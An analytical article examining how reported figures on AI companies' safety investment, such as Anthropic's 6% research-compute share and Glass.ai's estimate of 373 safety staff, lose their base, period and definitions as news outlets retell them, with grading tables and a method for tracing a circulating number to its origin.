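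| Estimate | Range given | Likely direction of error | Key assumption stated | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's staff count, in Olson's column | No | Partly | No | C |
| McAleese's staff count | No | Only in replies to readers | Partly | C |
| Study of company publications | Yes, for random variation | Partly | Yes | B |
| Anthropic's compute disclosure | No | Partly | Partly | C |

Olson's column is better than most newspaper reports of a statistic. She explains how Glass.ai treated vague job titles, admits that the search probably missed people and includes the companies' objections, but she gives no error rate. McAleese called his method a guess, but he gave single numbers without ranges and acknowledged the probable undercount only when readers raised it.

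The publication study gets the highest grade because its author calculated intervals, named what he thought was its biggest fault, and warned at the start that publications may have little to do with what he wanted to measure. After a reader asked, he published the language model's classifications so others can check them. The study doesn't get an A because the intervals cover only random variation, and "very robust" was too strong a description of Anthropic's decline.

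Anthropic gave the exact week, its rule for evenly split work and a warning that compute is an imperfect measure. However, its description "conservative" is only partly right, since a stricter rule for dual-purpose work might give a lower figure. The 12% figure also needed a clearer definition, since news outlets disagreed about what it measured. The grade is a C mainly because Anthropic has the logs, which outsiders don't, and could have used them to publish the safety share for every week of the quarter under two or three rules for dual-purpose work.

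Until it does, an analyst has to judge how typical the July week was. The following statement allows for a factor of two either way, which is an opinion and not a calculation:

According to Soni, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. This figure counts work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally. If that figure is accurate, work with no capability benefit took at most about 6% that week. Counting all dual-purpose work as safety would give a higher share, but outsiders cannot calculate it. Under Anthropic's definition, the share for the third quarter of 2026 was likely (55–80%) between 3% and 12%. Confidence in this range is low because it assumes that a single week, which the company chose and measured itself, was typical of the quarter.

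## How a figure loses its conditions as it spreads

A careful statement of how much of its research compute Anthropic devotes to safety takes about six sentences. Most people will only ever read one, written by someone with little space for the subject. A writer can easily shorten a figure in good faith, but doing so can double the apparent safety share or turn a count at four companies into a count of everyone.

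### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Reporters covering Anthropic's September 2026 post focused on the finding that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, and gave the compute figures much less space. Soni put them in the last paragraph, and the American broadcaster Scripps News gave them one sentence. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the exact dates.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Wording | What changed |
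|---|---|---|---|
| Soni | 17 September | About 6% of computing power for AI research went to safety "in a sample week in July", rising to 12% for research by AI | No exact dates |
| Mint | September | About 6% of AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, and about 12% for AI-driven research | Base and week kept |
| Ghaffary, for Bloomberg | 18 September, in Business Standard's copy | "between 6 to 12% of its computing resources" went toward safety monitoring | No week, no clear research base, no rule for evenly split work; two figures became a range |
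| Scripps News | September | Between 6% and 12% of computing resources "are dedicated to safety monitoring" | The same, and the past tense became the present |
| EconoTimes | 25 October | About 6% of AI research compute went to safety from 13 to 20 July; AI-driven research used about 12% | No rule for evenly split work; the 12% is no longer about safety |

The present tense in the Scripps version goes further than the original, since Anthropic presented its numbers as a snapshot.

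The word "monitoring" is doubtful, though not clearly wrong. Anthropic's post measures agent oversight and compute allocation separately, and the two versions that mention monitoring may have merged them, which would be an easy mistake. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research agents before it happens, so a reporter would have read about monitoring just before reaching the compute figures. But safety work can include monitoring, and Infobae's examples of safety work may not be a full list.

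OpenAI's 20% compute overhead for safety monitoring is added to the compute used to run its models, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute for safety work in general. Describing Anthropic's figure as "6% to 12% for safety monitoring" could lead readers to compare the two directly and wrongly conclude that OpenAI monitors its models two or three times as heavily as Anthropic.

The change of base affects the size of the number more. If half of Anthropic's compute goes to research, 6% of research compute is 3% of all compute. A reader who takes the Scripps sentence literally will believe the share is two to four times as high. Ghaffary's version is a little better because it adds that the percentage depends on the type of research, from which an attentive reader could infer that the base is research.

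Joining the two figures with "between" also wrongly implies that they are bounds on a single quantity, so a reader might reasonably settle on 9%. On most accounts, the 6% covers all research and the 12% covers only the part that AI agents carried out. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% isn't a safety share at all.

EconoTimes kept the base and the exact week, but that is little evidence that it interpreted the 12% correctly, since a writer can copy those details accurately and still misread the figure.

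### The 373 safety staff

The other count to spread in 2026 began as an estimate of staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson called it rough and said it came from Glass.ai. But in the first line of her column, she wrote that the number of people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", without limiting this to those four companies. She hedged the claim with "it appears" and "might", and gave the limit a few paragraphs later.

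Bloomberg's headline contrasted what the companies said with their headcounts. Mint reprinted the article under the headline "Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to? Their staff allocation data suggests not". A reader who saw only this headline would think the companies had released the data, but they had refused to, so Olson went to Glass.ai.

Two websites then retold the column. One was Mentat, and the other published Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight*. That article mentions news from two days after the column, so it appeared on 20 March at the earliest.

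| Source | Date | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, body of the column | 18 March 2026 | "373 people identified as working full time" on safe and trustworthy AI at four companies | Original |
| Olson, first line | 18 March 2026 | People focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" | No limit to four companies |
| Mint, headline | Reprint of the column | "Their staff allocation data" | An outside estimate sounds like company data |
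| Mentat | 21 March 2026 or later | "Parmy Olson counts roughly 373", or 3.4% | No Glass.ai; no replies from the companies |
| Intelligibberish | 20 March 2026 or later | "every person in the AI industry" who works to prevent catastrophic harm | No 373, no Glass.ai, no limit to four companies, no replies |

Intelligibberish presents the industry-wide version as Olson's conclusion. That version also narrows Glass.ai's broad definition of safety work to the prevention of catastrophic harm. Because it covers more companies but fewer kinds of work, nobody can tell whether the correct figure would be above or below 373.

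Taken literally, the title is wrong, because even the 604 full-time equivalents that McAleese estimated for technical safety work worldwide would not fit on most long-haul airliners. The article's text makes a narrower claim, about the AI industry, but Glass.ai didn't count Meta, Microsoft or any Chinese company.

Mentat is more careful with the number, warning that 373 isn't an audited figure and that alignment research, policy and trust-and-safety work are different jobs. But it calls the counting method undisclosed, although Olson describes it in the column. Mentat also lists the figures as paywalled, so its writer may not have seen the whole column, which Mint's readers could read in the reprint.

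Attributing the count to Olson instead of Glass.ai can make one source look like two. If one writer cites "Olson's tally" and another cites "the Glass.ai data", a third might conclude that a journalist and a research firm had independently reached the same number.

### The 1–3% of AI publications

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, says that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. The estimate appears to come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that uses software to sort a very large collection of research papers by subject. The observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022 was on safety.

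The 1 to 3% figure is a share of AI papers from everywhere, including universities and companies that have never built a frontier model. It isn't specific to OpenAI or Anthropic, and it doesn't measure money or staff. But two small edits can turn it into a spending figure. "1 to 3% of AI publications" is naturally shortened to "1 to 3% of AI research", which then becomes "1 to 3% of AI research spending".

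In the same article, Bengio and his colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The 1–3% figure is a share of publications worldwide, but a reader who compares it with that budget target could mistake the gap for a spending shortfall of a factor of ten or more.

In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety research made up about 15% of publications from five large companies. That is at least five times the share reported in *Science*, though it uses a broader definition of safety. It doesn't imply that safety receives 15% of the companies' spending, since they may publish less of their capability work than of their safety work.

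### What each change does to the number

Similar edits occur in all three cases, and their effects on a reader's estimate can be very unequal:

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The base widens | 6% of research compute becomes 6% of all compute | Doubles the apparent share if half of compute goes to research |
| A week becomes a standing fact | Compute that "went to" safety in July becomes compute that companies "dedicate" to it | Unknown; at the invented company Larkfield, a pre-launch week was twice the annual average |
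| An estimate becomes a count | A "rough estimate" becomes "Olson counts" | The number stays the same, but its error disappears |
| A range becomes one number | 1–3% becomes 2% | Hides a threefold uncertainty |

The third change is the hardest for a reader to notice. Plausible error rates for a profile search put the true number of safety staff anywhere from under 100 to over 600, but "roughly 373" sounds as if it could be off by only five or ten.

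The errors can also multiply. If a writer takes 6% from a week when safety work was twice its usual level and applies it to all compute instead of research compute, the result is four times too high when research uses half of all compute. Errors can also partly cancel, which is worse in one respect, because nobody has a reason to check a figure that comes out about right.

These edits favour different sides. The flight version makes the industry look more negligent than the data show, while "6% to 12% of computing resources" makes Anthropic look more generous. Lack of space explains both edits better than advocacy does, since the base and the period are the easiest details to cut while keeping a sentence understandable.

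Careful writers also drop a figure's conditions. Olson openly describes Glass.ai's method in her column, but in the same column she mentions OpenAI's promise "to use 20% of its computing power on safety research" without saying which compute, research and years it covered. The pledge wasn't her subject, and writers usually check an article's supporting figures less closely than its main one.

### A list of facts, checked against its source

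Reference pages are a particular risk because readers consult them for a number and rarely for the argument around it. Mentat's entry on the column ends with a short list headed "The facts", which gives the 373, the 3.4%, and a comparison between companies, with two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. The entry cites only Olson's column.

The text Mint reprinted supports the first two entries but not the third. Mentat's figures for xAI and OpenAI may come from a chart on Bloomberg's own page, or from different reporting, since Mentat writes that xAI's team "has been reported" at that size without saying by whom. The figures could be correct, but a reader can't confirm them from the source given.

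An analyst could turn these incomplete figures into an authoritative-looking table of safety shares by company in a few minutes. The table below demonstrates this and should not be quoted as an estimate. It uses staff totals from Intelligibberish, the reprinted column and earlier reports.

| Company | Safety staff | All staff | Safety share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 | 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000, depending on the source | 7.9%, 6.0% or 4.0% |
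| OpenAI | About 200 | About 4,500 | 4.4% |
| Google DeepMind | About 50, by subtraction | About 4,000 | 1.3% |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | At least 500, by subtraction | Under 1% |

The table is close to worthless, even though every number in it has some kind of origin. Anthropic ranks ahead of OpenAI under two of the three staff totals and behind it under the third. Google DeepMind's 50 depends on Mentat's figure of "about 200" for OpenAI. If OpenAI had 170, Google DeepMind would have about 80, and its share would rise from 1.3% to 2%. A reference page that printed only the last column, with one value for each company, would hide both problems.

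### What studies of citation have found

The same thing happens in scientific literature, where references let a researcher trace a claim back from paper to paper. The neurologist Steven Greenberg did this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, which the BMJ published in 2009. He examined the claim that beta amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them that concerned it.

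Greenberg found that authors mostly cited the supportive evidence. Papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim received only about 6% of the citations to original data. Many other papers, including reviews, repeated the claim without adding data, which made it seem better supported than it was. Some authors also cited hypotheses from earlier papers as established facts. Greenberg found the same distortions, sometimes used to justify funding, in grant applications obtained through a freedom of information request.

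His last kind of distortion resembles the change from "a rough estimate" to "Olson counts". Both websites also did something like the selective citation he describes by leaving out the companies' objection that the count was too low, which was the only contrary evidence in the column.

*Academic urban legends*, by the Norwegian anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal (*Social Studies of Science*, 2014), examines the story that people came to believe spinach is rich in iron because a misplaced decimal point made its iron content ten times too high. Rekdal traced the story through a 1995 article that warned about careless citation to a humorous 1981 piece in the BMJ that gave no source. The criminologist Mike Sutton had already looked for the original error and found no evidence of it. Later authors had cited the story as an example of why scholars should check their sources.

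Neither study can show how common such distortions are. Greenberg examined one claim in his own specialty, and Rekdal chose his case because it was remarkable. But both studies show that peer review and formal references don't prevent these distortions. News articles have neither safeguard and often don't link to the original, so there is little reason to expect fewer distortions in them.

### Does stating a range cost trust?

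Writers sometimes drop a range because they fear that showing uncertainty will make readers trust the number less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, published in PNAS in 2020. They ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, including a preregistered replication with a national sample and an experiment on the BBC News website with about 1,700 readers.

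Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how certain the number seemed, how much they trusted it and how trustworthy they found its source.

People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed in words or as a numerical range. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. The BBC experiment, which used a real news story about the labour market, had similar results.

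This is good evidence against leaving out a range for fear of losing readers, and so for writing "about 6%, and plausibly anywhere from 3% to 13%" rather than "roughly 6%". It is less certain to apply to AI companies, because most of the numbers in the experiments came from official or scientific sources that many readers already trusted, and readers might find a range evasive when it comes from a company that assesses itself. The researchers also measured what people thought straight after reading. They didn't test whether people who read a range still mention it when they tell a colleague, which is when most of the conditions are lost.

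### Checking a circulating figure

Suppose a newsletter claims that AI companies put only about 3% of their resources into safety. The sentence is invented, but the number is plausible, and an analyst who looks for support will find plenty. These steps show whether the support is real:

1. Find the first statement. Follow the links back, and search for less rounded versions of the figure, such as 3.4% or 373, because writers usually round as they retell. If a paywall blocks the original, look for a licensed reprint.
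2. Restore the base, the period and the definition, in the words of the first statement. If the retelling and the original use different words, such as "computing resources" and "research compute", treat them as different quantities until something shows that they are the same.
3. Count the independent origins. Ten articles about one company post have one origin, as a source tree shows.
4. Rewrite the sentence with its conditions and see whether the argument that relied on it still works.

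The 3% figure for safety investment could come from at least three sources. Glass.ai counted 373 people, or 3.4% of staff at four companies in March 2026. The range in *Science* tops out at 3% of AI publications worldwide. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute for one week in July equals about 3% of its total compute, if research uses half of the total.

The newsletter's author could cite all three figures, each near 3%, and appear to have strong confirmation. The third step alone wouldn't expose the problem, because the figures have separate origins. The second step shows that they don't confirm each other, because one is a share of staff, one of publications and one of compute. The compute figure also depends on an assumption about a different company, since Epoch AI made the estimate of one half for OpenAI.

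The conditions missing by the fourth step matter little if the newsletter is arguing that safety work is a small minority of what these companies do, since each of the three figures supports that in a different way. But if the newsletter goes on to calculate that the companies would need eleven times as much safety spending to reach a third, the calculation is invalid, because none of the three figures is a share of spending.

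An analyst who can't find the first statement of a figure shouldn't assume that the figure is false, because it may come from a document that has disappeared. But without a base and a period, the analyst can't convert the figure or compare it with others, so it can't go into an estimate.

### Can an imperfect figure prompt a better one?

One defence of rough figures is that they put pressure on the people who have the real data. A company that thinks an estimate is unfair can correct it, and the public then learns more than if everyone had waited for good numbers. Olson's column is a fair test of this argument because she gave the companies a chance to respond before and after Glass.ai's search.

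They gave her no staff numbers either time. Three of the four responded to the estimate, but only to object that it was too low.

Olson takes the lack of data as a sign that safety may not be the priority the companies claim. A company with an impressive number would have had a reason to publish it. But the lack of data is weak evidence of a small number, because these companies keep most things secret, as Olson also points out, including how they build their models and what data they train on. They may also have expected that publishing a headcount once would oblige them to update it every year and explain any fall.

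Six months later Anthropic did publish a safety share, but of compute rather than staff. There is little evidence that the column led to this, though the defence would be stronger if it had. Anthropic attributes its post to the growing automation of AI research and the debate about slowing it down, and the post appeared five days after its chief executive called for a slower pace. The pledge dispute doesn't help the defence either, since OpenAI didn't provide a percentage even after a letter from five senators.

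Rough figures have drawn better responses from individuals. Readers sent specific corrections to McAleese and to Delaney and colleagues, because both had published enough detail for someone to point to a duplicate entry or a missing paper.

That suggests the defence holds only when a figure is specific enough to correct. A critic who knows better can correct "40 people at Anthropic, working full time on technical safety, in September 2025", because it is easy to say which part is wrong. Nobody at Anthropic could usefully correct the claim that every AI safety researcher would fit on one flight. If the company replied that it has large teams working on safety, readers couldn't tell whether the two statements conflict.
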